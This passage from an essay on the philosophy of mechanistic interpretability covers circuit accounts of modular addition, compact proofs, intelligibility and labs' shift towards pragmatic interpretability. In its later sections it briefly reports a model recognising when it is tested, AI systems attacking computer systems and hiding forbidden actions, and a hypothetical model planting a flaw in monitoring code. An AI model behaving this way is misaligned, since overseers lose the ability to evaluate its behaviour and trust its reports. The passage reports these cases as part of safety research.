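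But Woodward's criterion does not favour a circuit account over a printout of all the arithmetic. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, points out that early versions of the theory give no reason to think that high-level explanations are ever better than fine-grained ones. With the full arithmetic, anyone can answer every what-if question that a circuit account answers, and many more, by changing a number and running the network again. If the circuit account is the better explanation, it must be for a reason other than Woodward's criterion.

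### Studying a network like an organism

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should investigate complex AI systems as they would investigate organisms, even though people built them. They contrast this with the usual practice in explainable AI of using separate tools for separate questions. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might learn from one such tool which change would have led to approval. That can be exactly what the applicant needs, but it does not show how the system works or what it will do with an unusual application.

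Supporters of this view cite CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A tool can highlight the label as the decisive part of the picture without showing why the model relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that labels on other objects will cause similar mistakes.

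Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. The researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to curves and traced their connections back towards the input. Neurons in the early layers respond to simple edges, neurons in later layers combine these edges into lines, and neurons in even later layers combine the lines into curves. To check whether the curve neurons had instead specialised in particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images with different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded to the curves. One of the researchers then used the account to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that the account would very probably have failed if it had been false.

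The curve circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be stated in a few sentences. This suggests an answer to Franklin-Hall's problem. Although a printout of the parameters contains the algorithm, a reader would still have to discover it.

Kästner and Crook reply to several objections. One is that large models are too complex. They answer that researchers look for patterns, which may involve many parameters and recur throughout a network. Another is that people lack the concepts to describe what a network does, and they answer that scientists have often had to invent new ones. Kästner and Crook claim only that these replies show the work is worth attempting, and the replies do show that. Evidence from a curve detector cannot establish whether the work succeeds for a large language model.

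### Explanations already in the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a reason to expect such algorithms inside networks. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They argue that a network that does well on inputs it was not trained on must have learned some regularity in its training data, and regularity makes data compressible. For example, a long table of a pendulum's positions can be reduced to one equation and a starting position. So a network that generalises should contain some compact structure responsible for its performance, and an account of that structure explains why the network generalises as it does.

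The argument does not cover everything a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb. They also say that not every compression is an explanation, since zipping a file does not obviously help anyone understand it.

They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself and leaves out the software around it, such as search tools or the procedure that draws each token.
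- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show that it is wrong.

The second property raises the question of how to tell whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a direction in the activations to represent French, the activations must carry information about whether the text is French, the network must use that information in its task, and a researcher must be able to make the network treat an English text as French by transplanting activations. They support their realism with the well-known argument that it would be a miracle if false scientific theories kept making successful new predictions.

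Some researchers call an account faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also requires the account's intermediate values to match the network's activations at each layer. For example, a pocket calculator and a child counting on her fingers both get 9 for 5 + 4, but an account of the child's steps doesn't describe how the calculator gets its answer.

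Proponents of the view acknowledge its limits. An explanation of one model may not explain a product that combines it with other models or tools. The precision an explanation needs depends on its use, and a safety guarantee needs more than a rough adjustment does. Most importantly, the approach assumes that people can understand most of what matters in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption Explanatory Optimism but do not argue that it is true. A network could contain a good explanation of its own behaviour that relies on concepts no human can learn.

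### Addition on a circle

A small transformer remains one of the best cases for the view. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get almost all the others right.

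Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did this. The algorithm is easier to follow with 7 numbers than with 113. With 7, the network should answer 2 for the sum 5 + 4, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

The network starts by placing the numbers on a circle. If p is the number at which counting starts again, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn. The whole number k is a frequency, which determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. With p = 7 and k = 1, each number lies a seventh of a turn beyond the one before. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle:

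- 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97)
- 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43)

Adding two numbers now amounts to adding two angles. If A and B are the angles of a and b, two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 5 and 4 the results are −0.22 and 0.97. These are also the coordinates of 2, because going nine sevenths of the way round a circle ends at the same place as going two sevenths.

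The network still has to turn this point into an answer. It compares the point with the position C of every candidate c, using a third identity:

score of c = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The scores for 5 + 4 are then:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The right answer, 2, wins because it is the only candidate for which the cosine reaches 1.

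With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answers 0.998, which leaves very little room for error. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. All five give their highest score to the right answer, but they give their next-highest scores to different wrong answers. If the five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

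In the trained network, the input weights place the numbers on the circles. The attention heads and neurons combine the angles, and the output weights compute and add the scores.

### Testing the account by intervention

Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. A close fit could still mislead, so they also altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. When they removed all the other frequencies, about 95 per cent of the total, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

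The researchers also replaced the activation of 433 of the 512 neurons with a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. The algorithm implies that the output weights compute the answer from ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed those ten, the loss rose from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

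This is strong evidence by Woodward's criterion, because the account correctly predicts which changes ruin the answers and which do not. If the network does better once researchers delete everything the account leaves out, the network runs a slightly messier version of the algorithm than the account describes.

The account also let the researchers detect the circuit before it showed in the network's answers. They went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies. The circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, while the answers to new pairs improved sharply only after about 9,400. Barez and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in networks of this kind.

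### Does the algorithm pass Levine's test?

The idealised algorithm passes this test, because someone who follows the proof cannot conceive of it giving its highest score to a wrong answer. The score of a candidate c is the cosine of k(a + b − c)/p turns, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when k(a + b − c)/p is a whole number. Since p is prime and k is not a multiple of it, p must then divide a + b − c. Only one candidate between 0 and p − 1 meets this condition, and it is the right answer.

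Like the explanation of boiling, this one shows when the result would be different. On a circle of 12 numbers with k = 2, the right answer would tie with the number six places away, because 12 is not prime and shares a factor with k.

The real network only approximates the algorithm. The simple formulas fit 79 of its neurons less well, and the account does not cover what these neurons contribute. To show that the network must answer correctly, we would also have to know that whatever the account leaves out never outweighs the right answer's lead, which is about 2.4 in the equal-weight version. We could check this by running all 12,769 pairs, but that would work just as well for someone who had never heard of the algorithm, so it would not support the account. A better check would use the account to prove something about the real weights.

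### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed such a check. They propose to judge how well people understand a network by how short a proof of its accuracy they can write, and how close the accuracy they can prove comes to the actual accuracy. Both measures are needed because either can be met without understanding the network. Anyone can prove in a line that it is right at least 0 per cent of the time, or prove its exact accuracy by running it on every input. Writing a proof that is both short and close to the actual accuracy requires understanding.

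They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no multilayer perceptron, and each started from different random weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one lower, so a 50 gets about forty times as much as a 47. It then copies whatever it attends to most into the output.

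Each proof combines a computation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. Where the researchers' account leaves part of the network unexplained, the proof assumes that this part does the worst it could. This is harsher than the usual intervention, which replaces the unexplained parts with average or random values.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used different amounts of the account. Three of them show the pattern, with the accuracies averaged over the 151 networks:

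| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Nearly the whole account | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The 95 per cent proof is short because the network's structure makes most checks unnecessary. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. The 70 per cent proof also relies on attention growing with the size of the number, so it can group all sufficiently small numbers and consider only the worst of them.

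These figures measure how far an account passes Levine's test. Given the network's weights, the shortest of the three proofs guarantees the right answer for about 70 per cent of sequences. The network also gets nearly all the others right, but that proof still lets us conceive of it getting them wrong.

The results also link the accuracy a proof can guarantee to how faithfully its explanation describes the network. Some of the short proofs treat the head's attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number. Among proofs of equal length, those for networks closer to this simple pattern tended to guarantee higher accuracy. The tendency was moderate, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

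The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. In the finished table of attention strengths, the size pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But the network produces that table by multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The errors do not combine that way in the actual network, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why.

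If they are right, this matters more for large models than for small ones, because errors could build up over many more layers. Some facts about why a network works would then have no compact explanation. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. That would make the method more practical, but it would no longer rule out failure in the way Levine's test requires. They also acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

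In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to their paper on the Explanatory View, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using compact proofs to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. The method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, so it gives a precise sense in which a circuit account can be better than the printout, something Woodward's criterion could not do. The printout is still more accurate, and how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

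### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks trained to add modulo 59 can learn quite different algorithms. Ordinary transformers tended to use the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Networks whose attention was fixed to weight every position equally used another algorithm, called the pizza.

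Both algorithms start with numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm adds their angles. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and in effect doubles its angle. In the earlier example, 5 is at about 257 degrees and 4 is at about 206. The halfway point is at about 231 degrees, and doubling this gives one full turn plus about 103 degrees, the position of 2.

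The methods differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. The halfway point moves closer to the centre as the two numbers move further apart on the circle, and this weakens the pizza's scores:

clock score of c = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza score of c = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer scores 1 with the clock and 0.90 with the pizza. For 5 + 2, it still scores 1 with the clock but only 0.22 with the pizza, because the points for 5 and 2 lie almost opposite each other on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles at once, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

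Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. With one circle, the network got 33 per cent of sums right, and none right for pairs at certain distances. With three circles, it got 91 per cent right. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on the distance in this way.

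A sceptic could take these results as evidence against the whole view. If two networks give the same answers by different algorithms, the algorithm seems incidental, and whatever explains the answers must be something the networks share. Defenders can reply that the question was why this particular network answered 2. Both networks get every sum right, so we can only tell which algorithm each one uses by examining its scores and inner workings. The difference also has consequences, because the networks would fail on different sums if someone damaged or simplified them. Levine's test supports the reply, because it too concerns one network at a time.

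The reply works for a single network, but it makes general knowledge harder to get. Kästner and Crook hope that insights will transfer from one model to another, partly because of an argument that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar solutions. The pizza algorithm does not refute that argument, because modular addition is an easy task. Still, Zhong and colleagues found it in networks similar in structure to those that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and anyone who had assumed that these networks also used the clock algorithm would have been wrong. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work to analyse in detail.

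The algorithm a network learns depends partly on its design. The clock has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. When the researchers moved gradually from fixed attention to normal attention, the learned algorithm changed from the pizza to the clock within a narrow range, and the change came later in wider networks. Researchers can therefore hope to learn which designs lead to which algorithms for tasks like this one, but they cannot assume that one circuit account holds for every network that gives the same answers.

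## The view that circuits describe without giving understanding

Someone who has followed the addition algorithm understands how that small network adds. Critics doubt that an account of a large language model, which might have thousands of parts, would give readers the same understanding. They can accept that the account is true and has passed every test by intervention, but they object that a person could read all of it and still not understand why the model behaved as it did.

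### The argument from trivial entailment

The argument starts from the full list of a model's weights:

1. The weights and the input together entail the score of every possible next token.
2. So the list of weights, with the rules for using it, passes Levine's test for any behaviour of the model.
3. Nobody understands the model by having the list.
4. So an account can pass Levine's test without giving anyone understanding.
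5. A circuit diagram with thousands of parts is shorter than the list, but still too long for a reader to take in.
6. So a correct circuit diagram may also fail to give understanding.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they do not refute Levine. The test sets a condition that every explanation must meet, but there may be others. Levine also admitted in 1983 that he had no theory of intelligibility, the quality that lets someone grasp an account and reason with it.

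On a stricter reading of the test, the second step is doubtful. In the boiling example, a person who follows the story about molecules cannot then conceive of the water failing to boil. Someone who reads a list of weights can still conceive of the scores coming out differently, and she believes they must come out as they do only because she trusts the computer. If a colleague told her that some other reply had scored higher than the refusal, she could not tell from the list that he was wrong. The list would therefore pass only for someone who could do billions of sums in her head.

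The fifth step is the weak one. A circuit diagram has labels and shows which parts act on which, so it is more than a shorter list. Whether that helps understanding depends on what understanding requires.

### De Regt on intelligibility

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists if its qualities help them to use it. De Regt suggests checking this by asking whether they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

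The standard example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Anyone who understands it can work out without an equation that heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside, because the molecules speed up and hit the walls harder and more often. They do need an equation to calculate how much the pressure rises.

De Regt and Dennis Dieks had earlier imagined an oracle whose predictions always come true (*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, 2005). These predictions would give no understanding, because nobody could see how the oracle arrived at them. A list of weights is much like this oracle, because the only way to use it is to run the model and read off the answer.

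The addition algorithm gives much more understanding. A reader can see without calculating that several circles separate the right answer from wrong ones more clearly than one does, because the wrong answers that come close differ from circle to circle. The circuit diagram of a large model lies somewhere in between, and its size alone does not determine where. A thousand parts that fall into six groups, each with a function that someone can state, may be easier to reason with than fifty parts that all affect one another.

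Intelligibility also depends on who is using the theory. Christiaan Huygens and other contemporaries of Newton could not accept a force that acted across empty space, but later physicists grew up with the idea and reasoned with it easily. A diagram that baffles people today might be intelligible to researchers with better concepts or more practice. De Regt distinguishes intelligibility from the feeling of understanding, which can mislead. Someone may find a neat diagram satisfying and still be unable to predict anything with it.

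### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether standard methods for studying brains lead to understanding by applying them to a chip whose workings were already known. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the 1970s in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, so they could record every one at every moment and remove any of them. The three "behaviours" they studied were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

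In one experiment, the researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. For a little under half of the transistors, removal made no difference. For a similar number, it stopped all three games, and for a small group it stopped only one. The transistors needed only for Donkey Kong are not specialized for that game. Each belongs to a simple general device, such as a circuit for adding binary digits, which the game happened to need. A neuroscientist who found a similar result in a brain might wrongly conclude that those parts were specialized for a single behavior.

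They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for nerve cells that respond to light. They found some, but these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled those in brain recordings. Another method, which looks for patterns shared by many transistors, picked out a few real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip's operations.

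Jonas and Kording compared these findings with an engineer's knowledge that transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these carry out a program's instructions. The methods revealed structure in the data but did not uncover this hierarchy. More data would not have helped, since the researchers already had all of it.

The study gives researchers who interpret networks by removing components a reason for caution. If a model stops refusing requests when they switch off a certain feature, the result may be sound, but "refusal feature" may still be as misleading a name as "Donkey Kong transistor".

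Engineers understand the 6502 very well as a mechanism, so the study shows that a set of methods failed, not that mechanisms are beyond understanding. The methods failed partly because the researchers searched the chip for something that was in the game cartridge. Circuit researchers can do more than remove parts one at a time. Nanda and colleagues, for example, tested the predictions of a specific algorithm.

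The chip's origin gives defenders less support. People designed it as a hierarchy because they could not have built it otherwise. Training does not require such a hierarchy, so a network may contain nothing that corresponds to adders and registers. Kording and Timothy Lillicrap later argued in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that researchers may find it easier to understand how a network learns than what it has learned.

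### Are large models too complex to follow?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models may have no mechanism that a person could follow. They class current models as complex systems, in which a huge number of parts interact through many weak connections and the whole has properties that a few of the same parts would not have. Scientists seldom explain such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists do not track every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

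Hendrycks and Hiscott base one argument on size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes (a terabyte is a billion kilobytes), while an explanation that someone can keep in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if anyone could compress a model's behaviour that far, it might have been possible to build a vastly smaller model in the first place. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

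This is a good reason not to expect a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but a weaker reason to give up on explaining single behaviours. Nobody could shorten a telephone directory to a paragraph without losing nearly all the numbers, but a paragraph is enough to explain how to look someone up in it and why the search for Mr Zimmer ends near the back. If much of a model's size comes from the facts it has stored, many of its behaviours may also have short explanations.

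Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, but much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. For example, "The model refuses requests about explosives" is a fair summary of one behavior. Nobody relying on that summary would expect the model to refuse to enlarge a photograph, although a researcher could trace the steps behind that refusal after it happened.

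Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the returns from more than a decade of research in the field have been "roughly nonexistent". They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The components the researchers found did the job less well when the question's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a result in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

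Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this record with examples of practical benefits. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for interpreting image classifiers to find a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to improvements in a different family of language models. Recent work also weighs against the suggestion that models have no parts people can describe. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) both report that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed.

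A method's failure is limited evidence that there is nothing to find, since Jonas and Kording's methods failed on a chip with an intelligible design. But the Chinchilla result suggests that an account of a large model may be tidy because it leaves things out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, for instance to make a model more honest. They point out that models often behave much the same even after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation matters more than any single part. Their argument is about the level at which to look for understanding. Meteorologists, for example, understand storms in terms of pressure, moisture and fronts. By de Regt's standard, an account based on large patterns would give understanding if people could reason with it. Many circuit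 accounts already use features spread over many neurons.

### Naming a part

Critics also complain that researchers often name a component and treat the name as an explanation. Molière made fun of doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. "The model refused because its refusal feature was active" can have much the same problem. If researchers chose the label because the model refuses whenever the feature is active, the sentence adds little to what we already knew.

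The label given to a neuron may itself be wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and saw a convincing pattern. When they repeated this with a different set of texts, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

A feature's name is useful when it is part of a claim about how components affect one another. If the words "blow up" led to the refusal through a feature for explosives, the woman's request would probably have succeeded with the word "enlarge". She can try this herself, and if it works, she would learn that the refusal depended on her wording rather than on a rule about family pictures. The objection therefore applies much more to a list of labelled features than to an account that also includes tested connections between them.

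### Degrees, teams and machines

Defenders of circuits can reply that understanding comes in degrees. A driver who knows that a flat battery will stop her car from starting understands less than a mechanic, but she understands something. Researchers could measure the degree of understanding by telling people which component they are about to change and asking what the model will do. People with the circuit account should predict better than people without it, provided that nobody may run the model, since otherwise anyone with the weights could compute the answer. Work on compact proofs applies a similar idea to small networks, favoring accounts that remove the need to check every input.

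Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, discusses two further measures in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the first, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what mattered about the feature. The second is a demanding version of the test for whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient.

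These measures make a vague question testable, but the results so far support the critics. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A technique that scores zero on a strict test may still give some understanding, just as a student who cannot prove a theorem may still know how to apply it.

Another reply is that a group can understand something that no single member fully understands. Probably no single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer's staff can together explain why a warning light came on. A team could divide up a large circuit account in the same way, with each member looking up the relevant part when a question arises.

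A commenter on Gao's post doubts that this would work for a neural network. To be certain of an answer about one part of a model, a person would need to know that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong, which again requires knowledge of the whole. Self-repair makes this a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. The problem is smaller for airliners because their designers limited how the parts could affect one another. A team can still give answers that are probably right. The commenter accepts that such answers have value, but asks how aiming for them differs from the more modest aims that Gao opposes.

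An AI system might be able to keep track of far more of the account than any team of people could. If it could reason with a circuit of a million parts, the account might be intelligible to it by de Regt's standard. People who merely accepted its conclusions would be like those who consult the oracle. They would gain more if the system could give them a short answer to a specific question about one behaviour, and an intervention that would show whether the answer was wrong. They could then understand that behaviour without understanding the model.

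If none of this works and some circuit accounts remain too long for anyone to follow, that would be a serious practical limit, but not an explanatory gap of Levine's kind. A reader who could keep the whole account in mind would see why the network's output had to follow, whereas a better memory would not help anyone see why the firing of C-fibres should hurt. Some networks may have no short explanation at all, as Gross and colleagues suspect of the way small errors cancel out. Such a network's behaviour would still follow from its parts, but no one could summarise how.

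### How research aims have changed

Some of the researchers who know circuit accounts best have stopped trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, measuring its progress on practical tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also led the study of the addition network. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

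Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that two cases influenced the decision. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave in Anthropic's safety tests, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it worked. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, so they could examine its behaviour properly. Attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

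The second case was the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, they tried to improve how well these tools reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda thinks they learned little. They then began to ask what the tools were good for. Sparse autoencoders were useful for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

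The subtraction in the first case let researchers control the model to some extent, but did not show them how it recognises a test. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this could become the normal result if laboratories judge interpretability research by practical measures, because projects that score well will survive whether or not they help anyone understand the model. But the pragmatic programme still includes questions about why a model did something. One of Nanda's examples is a model that puts a security flaw into important monitoring code. The flaw may just be the result of confusion, and developers will need a rigorous account of what happened before they can decide how to respond.

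Gao defends the older aim by comparing the alternatives to two ways of finding a fault in software. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and guess the cause from them, or use a debugger to look inside and discover that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why the fix works is more likely to foresee when it will fail.

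Gao points to progress in making circuits simpler. A well-known 2022 study found that a language model used more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 separate channels, for one simple task, and the study did not cover the multilayer perceptrons. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and he says that a day's work is often enough to understand such a circuit fully. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new models to have few connections instead of interpreting an existing one. Their work does show that a network's intelligibility depends partly on how developers train it. Gao accepts that a full understanding of neural networks may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

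Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim for years was to fully understand the mechanisms inside models, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour.

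These decisions are evidence about the effort and time needed to explain a leading model completely. People with strong incentives to succeed and full access to the models no longer expect a complete account soon enough to be worth waiting for. That supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical advice more than their suspicion that no such account exists, because researchers may abandon an achievable aim when progress is slow. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement argues that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories.

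The decisions also do not imply that partial circuit accounts explain nothing. Lindsey's second reason for the change at Anthropic is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation led it to act that way. They need to explain one event, and often don't need an account of the rest of the model.

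## The view that the answer lies in training

Suppose investigators trace one of these incidents to a feature, and the misbehaviour stops when they switch the feature off. They can still ask why the model had that feature. They cannot answer this by analysing circuits, because that analysis begins with weights that training has already set. Some researchers therefore use circuits to explain how a network produces a behaviour, and the objective, the data and the learning process to explain why the network has those circuits.

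### A short recipe for a large network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that, for now, we understand networks best through their training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they understand how the network tells a cat from a dog.

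They expect this difference to last, because most of the information in the weights comes from the world, and much of the world has no short description. Three rules are enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, because any short set leaves out many other rules that would help. Recognising everyday objects is more like Go. Most adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts do not follow from one another, so a network that uses them has to store each one.

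Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks. Their argument also applies less to single behaviours than to whole models, because some behaviours, such as modular addition, can be explained briefly.

The recipe is short only if we leave out the data. The code gives only the location of the photographs, and Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody could take in all of them. With the data and the random starting values added, the recipe determines the weights, so it passes Levine's test for anything the model does. But the list of weights also passes that test and gives no understanding. The recipe is even harder to use than the list, because we would have to train the model before we could run it to get an answer.

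Knowing how a network was trained helps us understand it when we can predict, without training it again, how a change in the training would change the result. Lillicrap and Kording have such predictions in mind when they say that engineers who want to alter a system gain far more from knowing its learning rule and loss function than from its weights. A good training explanation must therefore connect a particular part of the objective, data or procedure with the behaviour.

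### Why training favours circles

Researchers have proved such a connection for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds by turning numbers into angles on circles, but many other sets of weights would also get every sum right. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues asked why training arrives at the solution that uses circles.

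Morwani and colleagues' answer depends on the margin, which is how far the right answer's score is above the highest wrong answer's score. A network's overall margin is its smallest margin on any sum. Because larger weights would raise all the scores without changing any answers, they compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

Training often includes a small penalty on large weights:

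total loss = average prediction loss + λ × (size of the weights)^r

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and r is a fixed positive number. The prediction loss falls as the right answers pull further ahead, while the penalty makes it costly to achieve this with larger weights. The best network therefore gets as much margin as it can from weights of a given size. An earlier theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues makes this exact: as λ shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest total loss approach the largest possible margin.

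Morwani and colleagues then proved what a network with the largest margin looks like when it adds modulo a prime p. They assumed:

- one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input
- at least 4(p − 1) neurons
- training on all p² sums
- a particular measure of size, which adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and takes the cube root

Under these assumptions, each neuron in the best network uses a single frequency, and each of the (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

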